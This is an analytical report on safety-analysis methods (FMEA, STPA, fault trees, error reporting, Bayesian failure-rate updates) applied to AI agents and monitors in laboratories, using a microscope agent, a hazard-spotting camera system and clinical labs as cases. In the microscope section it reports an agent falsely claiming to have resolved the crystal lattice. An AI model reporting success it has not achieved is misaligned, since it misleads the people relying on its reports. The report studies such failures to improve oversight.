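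If somebody isn't wearing a coat, the system stops the robots, plays a spoken warning and alerts staff after ten minutes. After a possible accident or fire, it gives the model a map of the laboratory and prompts it for a place where the robots will be out of the way.

Because it was unsafe to light fires or stage emergencies near a moving robot, the team recorded people in the laboratory, with and without coats, standing or on the floor, and replayed the recordings. It also placed accidents and fires on the map at random.

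The headline figure of 88% for spotting hazards may be the average of two scores. On 900 difficult images, some with several people or partly hidden bodies, the best language-model scores were 90% for posture and 86% for lab coats. Such scores combine missed hazards with false alarms. The table lists the two separately for the posture test.

| Method | Missed people on the floor | False alarms for upright people | Overall accuracy |
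|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B (vision-language model) | 2% | 25% | 86% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 (vision-language model) | 3% | 17% | 90% |
| YOLOv8-pose (software that tracks body positions) | 37% | 2% | 81% |

LLaVA-Phi3 had the best accuracy and missed few people on the floor, but it took about 12 seconds per image, or 300 images an hour. If it raised false alarms at the same rate in a working laboratory as in the test, there would be about 50 an hour, and staff would soon ignore them. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before alerting staff, but it would then respond more slowly.

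The 95% figure covers only the choice of safe positions for three robots. An attempt succeeded if the robots didn't block each other, stayed away from the hazard and went to positions that existed. In the accident test, LLaVA-7B succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when it chose from a list that already excluded unsafe positions, but in only seven of 20 without a list. LLaVA-Phi3, which was better at spotting people on the floor, succeeded in only eight of 20 even with the safe list.

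Neither percentage measures how likely Chemist Eye is to prevent an injury. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues acknowledge that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, before the robots could reach safety. The group tested its two systems in its own laboratory, so another team would need to repeat the tests elsewhere before using the results to score an inventory.

### How a monitor changes an FMEA

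Like the interlock on the hot plate, a monitor lowers the detection score for the hazards it can recognise. If a camera and a gas sensor lower the score for "robot drives through spilled solvent" from 8 to 3, with severity at 7 and occurrence at 3, the RPN falls from 168 to 63. The team should base the new score on the miss rate for spills, since a monitor with high overall accuracy can still miss many of them.

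The inventory also needs rows for the monitor. These examples are invented, and their scores apply before anyone adds the safeguards in the last column.

| Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model dismisses a correct gas alarm because the floor looks clean | Robot enters flammable vapour | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 | Gas alarm keeps the robot stopped until a person checks |
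| Model chooses a position beside an injured person | Robot blocks help | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | Fixed code removes unsafe positions |
| Reflection on the floor looks like a spill | Robot waits for a reply; experiment is late | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 | Second camera angle; staff on call |
| Network router fails | All monitoring stations go silent together | 7 | 2 | 6 | 84 | Robots stop if the monitor sends no signal for five seconds |

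The router row describes a common-cause failure. Chemist Eye has several stations, so if one breaks the others can continue, but they all communicate through the same router and central computer.

In this example, three of the monitor's own rows have a higher RPN than the spill it now detects. The monitor may still be worthwhile, because its failures are fairly easy to test safely. Staff can unplug the router, shine a lamp on the floor, or put a person-shaped marker on the map. To test the gas alarm, they can hold a cloth with a little ethanol near the sensor while the camera points at a clean floor, and see whether the robot stays where it is.

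## A microscope agent and the failures nobody had listed

Staff can stage only the faults they think of. At Boston College in July 2026, an agent preparing a microscope ran into several that nobody had staged, including a bent tip, a jammed motor and a sample with no usable area within reach. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent interpreted these faults. A mistake could have lost the group a tip, a sample, some data or a day on the instrument, but it was unlikely to injure anyone.

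### A tip that nobody can see

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that crosses the gap. Plotting this current across the surface gives an image with atomic detail, according to the documentation for Scanbot, a program that automates such microscopes.

The current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nm between the tip and the surface. An atom 0.2 nm further from the surface than the tip's foremost atom therefore carries only about 1% as much current, so a good tip in effect measures with one atom. If two atoms stick out equally far, both carry current and each surface feature can appear twice. Measurements of a material's electronic properties also need a well-defined apex to be reliable, according to the University of California's *Automated Tip Conditioning ML-Based Software For Scanning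 Tunneling Spectroscopy*.

Operators repair a bad tip inside the microscope, a process called conditioning. They might apply a short voltage pulse or briefly push the tip into the surface, then take another image. Nobody can predict exactly what a pulse will do to the atoms at the end of the tip. In the Boston College experiment, one of two successive pulses made the image worse and the other improved it.

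The tip's condition is a hidden state because it affects the results, but the microscope has no sensor that shows how those atoms are arranged. The operator has to infer it from images that also depend on the sample, so a blurred image could mean a dirty tip or a dirty patch of surface. The current and the voltage are public states, which the agent can read directly.

Researchers had already automated tip conditioning. Rashidi and Wolkow (2018), in *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to detect a poor tip on hydrogen-covered silicon, so that software could recondition it. Cheng and colleagues argue that a scripted sequence can't condition a tip because the outcome of a pulse is unknown in advance. This seems too strong, since a program can pulse, check the image and pulse again. The case for using a language model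 is stronger when something happens that the programmer did not foresee, and the Boston College runs are most informative about those situations.

### What the agent could read and do

The group's harness, quailbot, connects a language model to the microscope's control software. A "workspace" file lists the settings and actions that the agent may use. The page for an earlier release of Quailbot calls this file the "automation contract". The agent has four tools:

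- `cli_get` reads a value.
- `cli_set` changes a setting.
- `cli_ramp` changes a setting gradually.
- `cli_action` runs a named action from the workspace file.

The last three can change the state of the microscope, so the harness rejects them unless a person has switched them on. It logs both rejected and successful calls.

After each change, the harness tries to collect the readings and images that the workspace file links to that action, and gives them to the model before its next turn. *Exploring the Automation Solution in Experimental Science in 2025*, a blog post on the developer's website, explains that the links direct the agent to the information it needs to check its own action. If a reading fails, the log records the failure so that a missing image isn't mistaken for a normal one.

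These links are a sensible safeguard, but a person has to choose them beforehand, so they cover only effects that the person expected and that the microscope can measure. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about the Model Hardware Standard. A common interface can pass on only the measurements and controls an instrument has, so some laboratories will need extra sensors or motors before an agent can do what a person does.

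The agent also had a brief apprenticeship with a human expert. It stored specific facts in a memory, such as a sequence of motor movements that is safe on one sample but dangerous on another. It stored general procedures as skills, including one for inferring hidden states. The agent could revise both during a run, and by the end of the experiments the memory held 40 entries. An inventory for this microscope would need the chemistry FMEA's row on errors in saved skills.

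### Two successes and how people checked them

The agent had to condition a tungsten tip on a crystal of iron telluride at 4.5 K (about −269 °C) until it gave a clear image of the atoms. It succeeded without help after launch in two runs, which took 70.8 and 116 minutes. In the second, the agent was told in the starting prompt that the positioner, the motor that makes large sideways moves between the tip and the sample, was jammed. That run therefore shows that the agent could work around a known fault, but not that it could have found the fault itself.

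In a run with no human input after launch, the readbacks twice differed from what the agent expected, and both times the agent changed its next action. A fixed list of commands could not have done this, though a program with suitable checks might have.

An expert checked the results, and the researchers also calculated a score called BraggZ from the images before and after conditioning. Atoms in a crystal repeat at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which separates an image into repeating patterns, turns this regularity into bright spots called Bragg peaks. The researchers looked for four related peaks at the spacing of the tellurium atoms and four at the spacing of the iron atoms, and used whichever set was stronger. The score is

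BraggZ = (S − B) / D

where S is the average strength of the four peaks, B is the median strength of the surrounding background and D is the background's typical deviation from that median. If the peaks averaged 50, the background 10 and the deviation 4, BraggZ would be 10.

Cheng and colleagues inspected the image as well as using the BraggZ score, and they set no pass mark for the score. This was wise because a tip with two apexes can also score well, since it superimposes two copies of the same lattice with the same spacing. A laboratory that let an agent stop as soon as BraggZ passed a set threshold could end up with double tips.

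One run produced a tip that was also sensitive to magnetism, which the task had not requested. The paper suggests that an agent might be able to prepare such tips systematically, but one unplanned case is weak evidence for that. The same result could be a failure for someone who wanted an ordinary tip, because magnetic patterns would appear in the image alongside the atoms.

Two successes show that an agent can do the task, but they do not establish a success rate, especially since the paper reports the other cases as examples of specific problems.

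### The bent tip

In one run, the images repeatedly showed abnormalities and the current kept spiking. The agent claimed at one point to have resolved the crystal lattice, and also proposed that the tip had a second apex. It tried each of its conditioning options in turn and stopped when it ran out.

The agent never identified that the tip was bent, and it had no camera or other direct view of the tip's shape. Its diagnosis was wrong, but it was right to stop. A person then took over and could not resolve the lattice either, so an expert at the controls would probably not have saved the session.

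The false claim about the lattice is more worrying because the laboratory could have gone on to collect data with a bad tip if it had believed the agent. "Agent reports a successful tip when the lattice is not resolved" therefore needs its own row, with a check outside the model as the safeguard.

### The positioner that hardly moved

In another run, nobody told the agent that the positioner was jammed. After 6,000 commanded steps, the positioner had moved about 6.5 nm, or roughly 0.001 nm per step. If a normal step were 50 nm (an invented but plausible figure), the expected travel would have been 0.3 mm, about 46,000 times the actual distance.

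The agent saw that the tip kept landing in places that looked wrong. It suggested that the tip had landed on something like epoxy or had walked off the crystal. Both explanations assume that the tip had travelled. The agent did not consider the jam, and it had no position measurement that could have revealed it.

The agent eventually recognised that its record contained commands, not physical positions, so it could not be sure where the tip was. This was useful because an agent that knows this much can stop and ask someone to check the motor, even if it does not know what is wrong. The run recovered only after someone disclosed the jam and the motor's drive setting was changed.

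Cheng and colleagues attribute the agent's wrong explanations in this case and the bent-tip case to its apprenticeship. The agent had learned about multiple apexes, contaminated surfaces and epoxy, and it kept returning to them as explanations. In effect, it had its own short list of failure causes, which included neither a bent tip nor a jam. Genentech's agent similarly treated bubbles as a settings problem until people explained the physical cause.

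A smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, handled the jam worse than the agent in the 116-minute run, although its starting prompt also disclosed the fault. It commanded longer and longer moves, up to 3,000 steps at a time, and never delivered a good tip, even after a person sent a message to resume the run. At the rate measured in the other run, 3,000 steps would move the tip about 3 nm. But a jammed motor can come free, and at 50 nm a step, the same command could then move the tip 0.15 mm, possibly off the crystal.

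With only one run per model, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the model, but it gives a laboratory a reason to repeat its tests before switching to a cheaper model. Limiting the number of steps between position checks would be a better safeguard than the warning in the prompt.

### The sample that needed turning

The third problem came up in a 222-minute run. The agent had trouble finding a clean region of the crystal and proposed replacing the tip, although the tip may already have been close to the required condition. The agent needed a fresh area of crystal, and the only way to expose one was to turn the sample holder by hand. After a person rotated it by 120 degrees, the agent produced a good tip.

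Better reasoning might have led the agent to ask for the rotation sooner, but the agent could not have turned the holder itself, because the software had no command for it. If the group had replaced the tip, they would have thrown away one that was possibly fine, prepared a new one and gone back to the same unusable patch.

In all three cases the agent noticed that something was wrong but made mistakes in diagnosing the cause or responding to it. Cheng and colleagues point to similar reports from other physics laboratories. In one, with trapped ions, people had to step in because the agent did not recognise that an unsuccessful approach needed rethinking. In another, with a quantum sensor, an agent could miss how a small calibration error affected a later measurement.

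They recommend testing agents on hidden states, uncertain actions and missing controls, and on whether an agent recognises that it needs help. A laboratory could do this cheaply with the positioner. Staff could withdraw the tip to a safe distance, disconnect the motor without telling the agent, and count how many moves the agent commands before it questions whether the motor is working.

### STPA and the control loop

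System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits cases like the jam, where the agent's response matters as much as the broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

The first step is to decide which losses matter and which conditions could lead to them. In STPA, losses can include a failed mission or poor performance, so "unsafe" need not refer to injury. For the microscope, the losses could be a damaged tip or sample, misleading data and wasted instrument time. The hazards would include uncontrolled contact between the tip and the surface, and the agent lacking accurate information about where the tip is on the sample.

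The second step is to draw the control loop. The controller, here the agent, sends commands to actuators such as the positioner, which act on the controlled process (the tip and the sample). Sensors measure the result and return the readings to the controller as feedback. A full diagram would also include the harness and the person who can stop the run.

The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its estimate of the current state of the process. In a thermostat, this may be a single stored temperature. In a language-model agent, the process model is spread across the conversation, the memory and the skills, so an analyst can't inspect it in one place. During the undisclosed jam, the agent's process model placed the tip far from its starting point, but the tip had barely moved.

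A wrong process model can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs had sensitive touch sensors. The sensors produced false signals as the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

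### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. In the table below, the second and fourth examples come from the Boston College runs and the other two are invented.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the microscope |
|---|---|
| Agent does not give a command when it is needed | Agent does not withdraw the tip when the current spikes |
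| Agent gives a command when it is unsafe | Agent commands 3,000 steps while the positioner is jammed |
| Agent gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Agent moves the positioner before withdrawing the tip |
| Agent stops a command too soon or applies it too long | A ramp makes each tip shake last far longer than planned |

A tip shake is a short movement intended to change the end of the tip. In the Boston College experiment, a ramp made each shake last much longer than planned because it moved through a series of intermediate values, each of which took time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shake should last 0.2 seconds. If the ramp passes through 100 values on the way in and 100 on the way out, and each takes 0.05 seconds, the shake lasts 10 seconds.

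A check on movement size would pass this command because every value is within the limits. The laboratory would need a limit on duration as well. It could also let the microscope's own controller time the whole shake, so that delays between the agent's software and the instrument don't add up.

The "too long" category applies only to a continuous action. An analyst could instead describe the shake as two commands, one to push the tip in and one to pull it out. The fault would then be that the second command came too late, which belongs in the third category. The analysis covers the same problem either way, as Leveson and Thomas explain for an aircraft's brakes.

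Each entry must also state the context that makes the command unsafe. "Agent commands 3,000 steps" is incomplete because that move might be reasonable on a working positioner. "Agent commands 3,000 steps while the positioner is jammed" is better. The context should describe only the real situation. What the controller believes about it belongs in the fourth step, which looks for causes.

Some of those causes lead the controller to give an unsafe command, and the others make a good command fail on its way to the process. The jam involves both kinds. The positioner received its commands but hardly responded, and the agent then planned further moves as if it had responded. Leveson and Thomas describe the agent's error as a common flaw, in which a controller assumes that its earlier commands worked, and warn that it is especially relevant when there is no feedback. An analyst who followed this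 advice in 2018 would have asked how the agent could know that the positioner had moved.

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 STPA studies of machine learning and found that most analysed only the system in operation. By their table, only two also modelled how developers had built it. All 31 treated the model as a single component. Qi and colleagues propose extending the control-loop diagram to the training data and the layers inside the model. A laboratory that rents a language model can't do that, but it could add a loop for the apprenticeship, with the expert as the controller and the agent's memory as the controlled process. Drawing this loop would prompt the laboratory to ask which faults the expert had not taught the agent.

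### Which method would have listed the failures?

The table gives a rough judgement of how directly each method would lead a competent team to the four failures. It assumes the team has not yet seen them, because it is easy to say afterwards that a method would have found a problem.

| Failure | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent tip that the agent can't identify | Lists the bend if the tip has its own row | Lists it as a cause of "no clear image" | Finds the missing feedback, but may not name the bend |
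| Jammed positioner that the agent believes has moved | Lists the jam; may miss the false belief | Can combine the two if the analyst thinks of both | Leads directly to both |
| No clean region within reach, and no command to turn the sample | Missed by a list of parts; possible in a list of steps | Possible if the unwanted event is "no usable tip" | Finds the missing command if the diagram includes sample changes |
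| Shake that lasts too long | Possible if each command has its own row | Unlikely unless the analyst already suspects timing | Has a category for it |

FMEA deserves more credit here than its critics usually give it. An engineer would list "fails to move on command" among the first failure modes for a motor, and "bent" is an obvious entry for a thin metal tip. As with Genentech's bubbles, though, a single detection score is not enough, because the agent would deserve a good score for noticing the bent tip and a poor one for identifying it.

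In a fault tree for "tip is far from its recorded position", the analyst would look for ways the positioner could fail to move while the agent records a move. The positioner has no position sensor, so no sensor has to fail for the error to go unnoticed. The minimal cut set is therefore a jam together with the agent's assumption that the command worked. This is a clear argument for buying a sensor, or for comparing images before and after each move. But "each shake lasts too long" would appear only in a tree about damaged tips, and only if somebody had thought about timing.

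STPA handles the shake and the false position most directly. It helps less with the physical details, because asking about missing feedback does not produce a list of the ways tungsten can deform. It also does not estimate likelihood, as Rismani and colleagues note, so a laboratory with 60 unsafe control actions would still have to decide which to fix first. The list can also grow long, because Leveson and Thomas advise keeping an entry even if a safeguard already exists, since safeguards can fail.

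All three methods depend on what the team knows, as the two hospital FMEAs showed. A team could reasonably use STPA to examine the agent's commands and feedback, then rely on an FMEA for the individual parts.

### A controlled experiment with 21 students

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim for STPA. They say that in all the comparisons they know of, it found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Leveson developed the method, and they cite a set of workshop presentations as support.

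In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested the three methods under more controlled conditions at the University of Stuttgart. The 21 participants (16 master's students and five bachelor's students) all had some background in software for embedded systems. Most had little experience of safety analysis, though five had studied fault trees or FMEA.

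The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a controller for train doors, an anti-lock brake and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. This paired every method once with every system and once with every group, so a strong group or an easy system would not favour a single method. The students had two hours of training before each task and two hours to complete it. They had to write safety requirements for the software, such as a rule that the train doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

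Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the number of requirements each method produced with the total from all three, and called this recall. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and measured the share of types each method covered.

| Average result | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
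| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness between the methods were statistically significant. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two, which contradicts, at least for beginners, the claim that it is cheaper. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but they considered STPA more applicable to the task than FMEA.

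STPA had only a small advantage over FMEA per hour of work, producing about 23% of the total requirements compared with about 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more requirements with extra time.

There was no known list of correct answers to compare against, although the word "recall" suggests one. The three averages add up to 100%, which would happen if no two methods ever produced the same requirement, or if the total counted shared requirements more than once. In either case, the figure is each method's share of everything the students wrote down. A group that split one requirement into two would raise its own score and lower everyone else's, even if the split added nothing.

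The score for types has a different weakness. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took their categories partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, so a method built around control flaws may cover more of the categories.

The results for effectiveness also rest on only nine reports, three for each method, because the students worked in groups. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals and that the small number of participants limits how far the results apply. None of the three systems contained a language model, and the students looked for software requirements rather than hardware faults such as bent tips or jammed motors.

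The experiment supports trying STPA on an agent's commands, but it doesn't show how many real failures any of the methods would have predicted. The microscope could provide a better test. Cheng and colleagues plan to release the agents' transcripts and logs from July 2026 when the paper is published. Several teams could analyse the microscope using only its manual and the workspace file, then check the logs to count how many of the recorded failures they had listed.

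## How clinical laboratories update a failure inventory from error reports

Some hospitals have compared their lists of possible failures with the errors that staff reported. Clinical laboratories, which test patients' samples, can also use the reports to revise the list. Two laboratories, in South Korea and China, have published their methods for doing this. Neither used an AI agent, but both handle far more samples than any self-driving laboratory. The Chinese one also runs automated lines with little supervision.

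### From an error report to an entry

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) is a loop in which somebody reports a failure, a team analyses it and corrects the cause, and somebody checks that the correction worked. It starts from failures that have happened, unlike FMEA, which starts from possible failures. *Development and Application of Computerized Risk Registry and Management Tool* (Chang, Yoo and Kim, 2021) describes a register that combines the two methods at a 670-bed South Korean hospital.

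An error report becomes an entry in four steps:

1. A member of staff opens a form on any computer in the laboratory and describes the failure, its effect and its cause. The form asks for the stage of testing, the date of the failure and the date of the report.
2. A team scores the entry. It consists of the person responsible for the area, the quality manager, the laboratory manager and the director.
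3. The team plans a correction if the risk is moderate or high. A low-risk entry needs no further action, but the team keeps monitoring it.
4. After the correction, the team records the result and scores the entry again.

For potential failures, each unit holds meetings to think of them, and the entries then go through the same scoring.

The gap between the two dates shows how long a failure went unnoticed, which is direct evidence for the detection score, although Chang and colleagues don't report the gaps.

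Each of the three scores runs from 1 to 5, so their product, the risk priority number (RPN), can be at most 125. Occurrence ranges from once in a lifetime to once a week, and detection from always noticed to never noticed. In the register, an RPN of 20 or more counts as high risk and one below 10 as low.

In 2020 staff entered 103 cases, of which 32 had happened and 71 were only possible. The article's methods and table assign the 32 to FRACAS, which fits the definitions, but its text swaps the labels and assigns them to FMEA. The team rated 22 cases as high risk, 26 as moderate and 55 as low. After corrections, the RPN fell for every high-risk case and all but one moderate case. However, the team assigned these new scores itself, and Chang and colleagues don't report whether the same errors became rarer.

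The laboratory ran about 5.5 million tests that year, so 32 actual failures would be about one in 170,000. The true rate was almost certainly higher, because reporting was voluntary. The urine testing unit entered two cases for 154,479 tests, while the unit that handles tests sent to outside laboratories entered 14 for 37,545, about 29 times as many per test. Some of the difference may be real, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varied with the department and the person in charge.

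### Did staff expect the failures that happened?

Chang and colleagues did not compare expected failures with observed ones. Their counts allow a rough comparison by stage of testing.

| Stage | Possible failures (71) | Actual failures (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting the test | 11% | 3% |
| Before the sample reaches the laboratory | 27% | 22% |
| After arrival, before analysis | 17% | 19% |
| Analysis | 28% | 25% |
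| After analysis | 17% | 31% |

The two columns are fairly similar, except that failures after analysis made up a larger share of the reports than of the list from staff meetings. With only 32 reports, even that difference could be chance. The table also can't show whether staff foresaw the particular failures that were reported. A team could correctly predict that a quarter of all failures would arise during analysis and still list the wrong ones.

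*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes how a radiotherapy department at a German hospital compared error reports with its existing failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The department put 23 failure modes from the FMEA on reporting screens, and staff pressed the button for the failure they had seen or chose "create a new issue". They sent 304 reports in 15 months, and 133 were relevant to the FMEA. Of these, 91 matched a listed failure. The other 42 led the department to add 16 new failure modes, including an administrator creating a second file for a patient after mistyping a birthday.

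The relevant reports included 37 adverse events and near misses, and the original list covered 22 of them (59%). The figure was also 59% in the English hospital trust that Shebl and colleagues studied. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found that an FMEA at a British radiotherapy centre had anticipated 25 of 38 incidents (66%). The three studies counted incidents differently, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, a laboratory that writes its first inventory for an agent should probably expect to miss at least a third of what goes wrong, and more if nobody there has run an agent before.

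The 16 failures that the German department's original inventory missed were not minor, since their risk priority numbers (RPNs) did not differ significantly from those of the original 23. However, Kornek and colleagues had left out reports with negligible effects, which makes the additions look more serious as a group.

Reports were much less useful for correcting the occurrence scores. Kornek and colleagues used a sequential test, which checks as reports arrive whether they fit the current score or the next one up. After ten months, they could raise one score, for organs that a doctor had failed to outline or outlined wrongly, from "several times a year" to "once a month". The other 38 did not change because there were too few reports for each. They never lowered a score, since a lack of reports can mean that people have stopped reporting. They suggest counting successes automatically from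 the department's database instead.

### Three automated lines in Shenzhen

A laboratory at Peking University Shenzhen Hospital based some of its occurrence scores on equipment logs. *A Hybrid Qualitative–Quantitative FMEA Model for Risk Management in Clinical Laboratory Automation* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the laboratory's three automated lines, made by Roche, Abbott and Beckman, which carry blood samples through preparation, analysis and storage. The lines handled about 1.4 million samples in the study's first year, July 2022 to June 2023. The team counted failures using the logs and other records, and used questionnaires and expert panels for those that were hard to count. It then introduced new safeguards and scored the entries again for 2024.

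The table gives the results for the Beckman line, the busiest of the three. Each score is again from 1 to 5, and the scores are listed in the order severity, occurrence and detection.

| Failure mode | Before | After | Frequency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample arrives late | 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 | 4 × 5 × 1 = 20 | 11.5% of samples; 2.1% |
| Quality control test fails | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | 801 a year; 550 |
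| Hardware fails | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | 5 × 5 × 1 = 25 | Weekly; weekly |
| Software fails | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | 5 × 1 × 3 = 15 | Quarterly; less than yearly, judging by the score |
| Reagent expires or spoils | 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 | 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 | Quarterly; yearly |
| Result doesn't fit the patient's condition | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | Weekly; weekly |

Every RPN fell by at least half, but in four of the six rows the occurrence score did not change. Hardware still failed every week, and its severity score rose. Its RPN fell from 80 to 25 only because the team had installed a dashboard that displays faults immediately, which qualifies for the best detection score. Earlier notice is useful, but a manager who saw only the RPNs might think the machines had become more reliable.

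The occurrence score also does not reflect the largest improvement. Late samples fell from about 95,000 a year to 19,000, but the score stayed at 5 because that is the highest score and covers any failure that happens at least once a week.

A scale based on events per year can also give busier lines worse scores when their error rates are the same. Wei and colleagues give the same rate of wrong tubes for all three lines, 0.0016% of samples. That is about two a year on the Roche line, eight on the Abbott line and 13 on the Beckman line, so the occurrence scores are 2, 3 and 4. An agent that doubled its workload could likewise get a worse score without making more mistakes per run. An inventory for an agent should therefore include the number of failures and the number of runs, and any score should be calculated from those.

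The study compares one year with another, without a control laboratory. It can't separate the effects of measures that the hospital introduced together, or rule out other causes, such as more experienced staff. The team also selected entries for their high scores, some of which probably came from an unusually bad year and would have fallen anyway (regression to the mean). The study describes no blinded scoring, so whoever assigned the second set of scores presumably knew about the new equipment.

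The Roche line provides a partial, unplanned comparison. Late samples fell by about 80% on the Abbott and Beckman lines, which got pneumatic tubes that carry samples across the hospital as soon as staff collect them. Late samples also fell by half on the Roche line, which got a dashboard and a better manual routine but no tubes, so the tubes probably account for only part of the improvement on the other two lines. A laboratory that adds a safeguard for its agent could plan such a comparison, for example by installing a new unit check at one of two similar stations first.

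### Revising a failure rate from run logs

An agent's harness can log every call, so the laboratory knows how many runs succeeded as well as how many failed. Suppose the failure mode is "agent sends a volume in the wrong unit". Before the first run, the team guesses that this will happen once in 1,000 runs, and it trusts the guess as much as it would trust 1,000 actual runs. The log then records three failures in 500 runs. The revised rate is

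(1 + 3) / (1,000 + 500) = 4 / 1,500, or about 0.27%

This is a simple case of Bayesian updating, in which the team's initial guess is called the prior. The log alone would give a rate of 0.6%, and the prior alone would give 0.1%. The revised rate depends on how much the team trusts the prior. If the team had given it the weight of only 100 runs, the revised rate would be 3.1 / 600, or 0.52%.

The team should report the rate with a measure of its uncertainty. If a beta distribution (the usual choice for an unknown probability) describes what the team knows about the rate, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.52%.

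Now the laboratory replaces the model. The old runs are still evidence, because the driver, the pump and the chemists' requests are the same, but they are weaker evidence. The team decides to count them at one fifth of their value, so 4 failures in 1,500 runs become 0.8 in 300. The estimate is still 0.27%, but the 95% upper limit rises to 0.86%. If the new model then completes 200 runs without this failure, the calculation is

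0.8 / (300 + 200) = 0.8 / 500, or 0.16%

The estimate has fallen by 40%, but the upper limit has only returned to 0.52%, where it was before the change. The laboratory therefore has no more assurance than before that the rate is low.

### Why the weight is a judgement

The log contains no evidence that one fifth is the right weight, so the next table shows the results for the same 200 clean runs with other weights. The last row uses only the new runs, with the zero-failure bound from the fault tests at Carnegie Mellon.

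| Weight of old evidence | Evidence after 200 clean runs | Estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 1,700 | 0.24% | 0.46% |
| 1/2 | 2 in 950 | 0.21% | 0.50% |
| 1/5 | 0.8 in 500 | 0.16% | 0.52% |
| 0 | 0 in 200 | 0% | 1.5% |

The estimate falls as the team discards more of the old evidence, which contains all the failures. A team that wanted its agent to look safe could give the old evidence a low weight and report only the estimate. The upper limit rises as the estimate falls, so an inventory should store both, along with the weight and the reason for it.

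*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) deals with the same problem in engineering. It argues that only expert judgement can assess how a design change affects reliability, and that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs the information in the old data. Adding new data to the old as if nothing had changed makes the result look more certain than it is. The paper recommends estimating the effect of the change. Giving the old data a fixed weight widens the uncertainty around the old rate but doesn't estimate that effect. The new model may be ten times better at units, or it may write volumes in a format that the driver misreads.

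People usually replace a model because they expect the new one to be better, so they may be tempted to credit it with the old model's good record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, proposes a conservative Bayesian method for assessing new software that people believe is better than the software it replaces.

The weight given to old evidence should also differ between entries. A new language model has little effect on how often a relay sticks, so nearly all the evidence for that entry can be kept, but most of the old evidence on unit errors may be worthless. If the laboratory replaces the gripper instead, the evidence on unit errors still applies, but most of the evidence on displaced probes does not. A team can choose the weights less arbitrarily by giving the old and new models the same 200 requests, with the pump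 disconnected, and comparing their errors.

### Which runs count

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. If all three unit errors came from one faulty saved skill on the same night, the laboratory has observed only one independent failure.

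Zhao also distinguishes tests that search for faults, such as fault injection, from tests that estimate how often a system will fail in use. If staff send the agent 50 deliberately confusing requests and it gets ten wrong, adding "10 in 50" to the log would greatly exaggerate the failure rate. The inventory should list the ten errors as evidence that the failure is possible, and the rate should come from ordinary runs.

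A longer inventory doesn't mean a more dangerous laboratory, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

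Logs count only the failures that the software detects. When AutoLabs' models treated a diluted stock as the pure chemical, every step would have looked normal in a log. To find such failures, a laboratory could have a person check 50 randomly chosen runs each month. If those checks suggested that the log catches only half of the unit errors, the three recorded failures would represent about six, and the first estimate would rise from 0.27% to 7 / 1,500, or 0.47%.

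### What each entry has to store

The team cannot make any of these revisions if the entry records only a score, because it has to know which system produced the evidence. The example below is invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Agent sends a volume in the wrong unit |
| Model | Exact version, with the date it went into use |
| Prompt | Version 14 |
| Skills | `dilute_stock`, version 3 |
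| Driver | Pump driver 2.1 |
| Evidence | 3 failures in 500 ordinary runs, with links to the logs; prior worth 1 in 1,000; 20 injected errors, all blocked |
| Date | Runs from 1 to 30 September; last review 2 October |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the pump station |
| Reopens after | New model or driver; change to `dilute_stock` or to the prompt's section on units; any unit error |

The last row saves the most work. A new instruction about concentrations should reopen this entry, but a prompt edit to how the agent greets the chemist shouldn't. The entry needs an owner because without one it will probably stay open once reopened.

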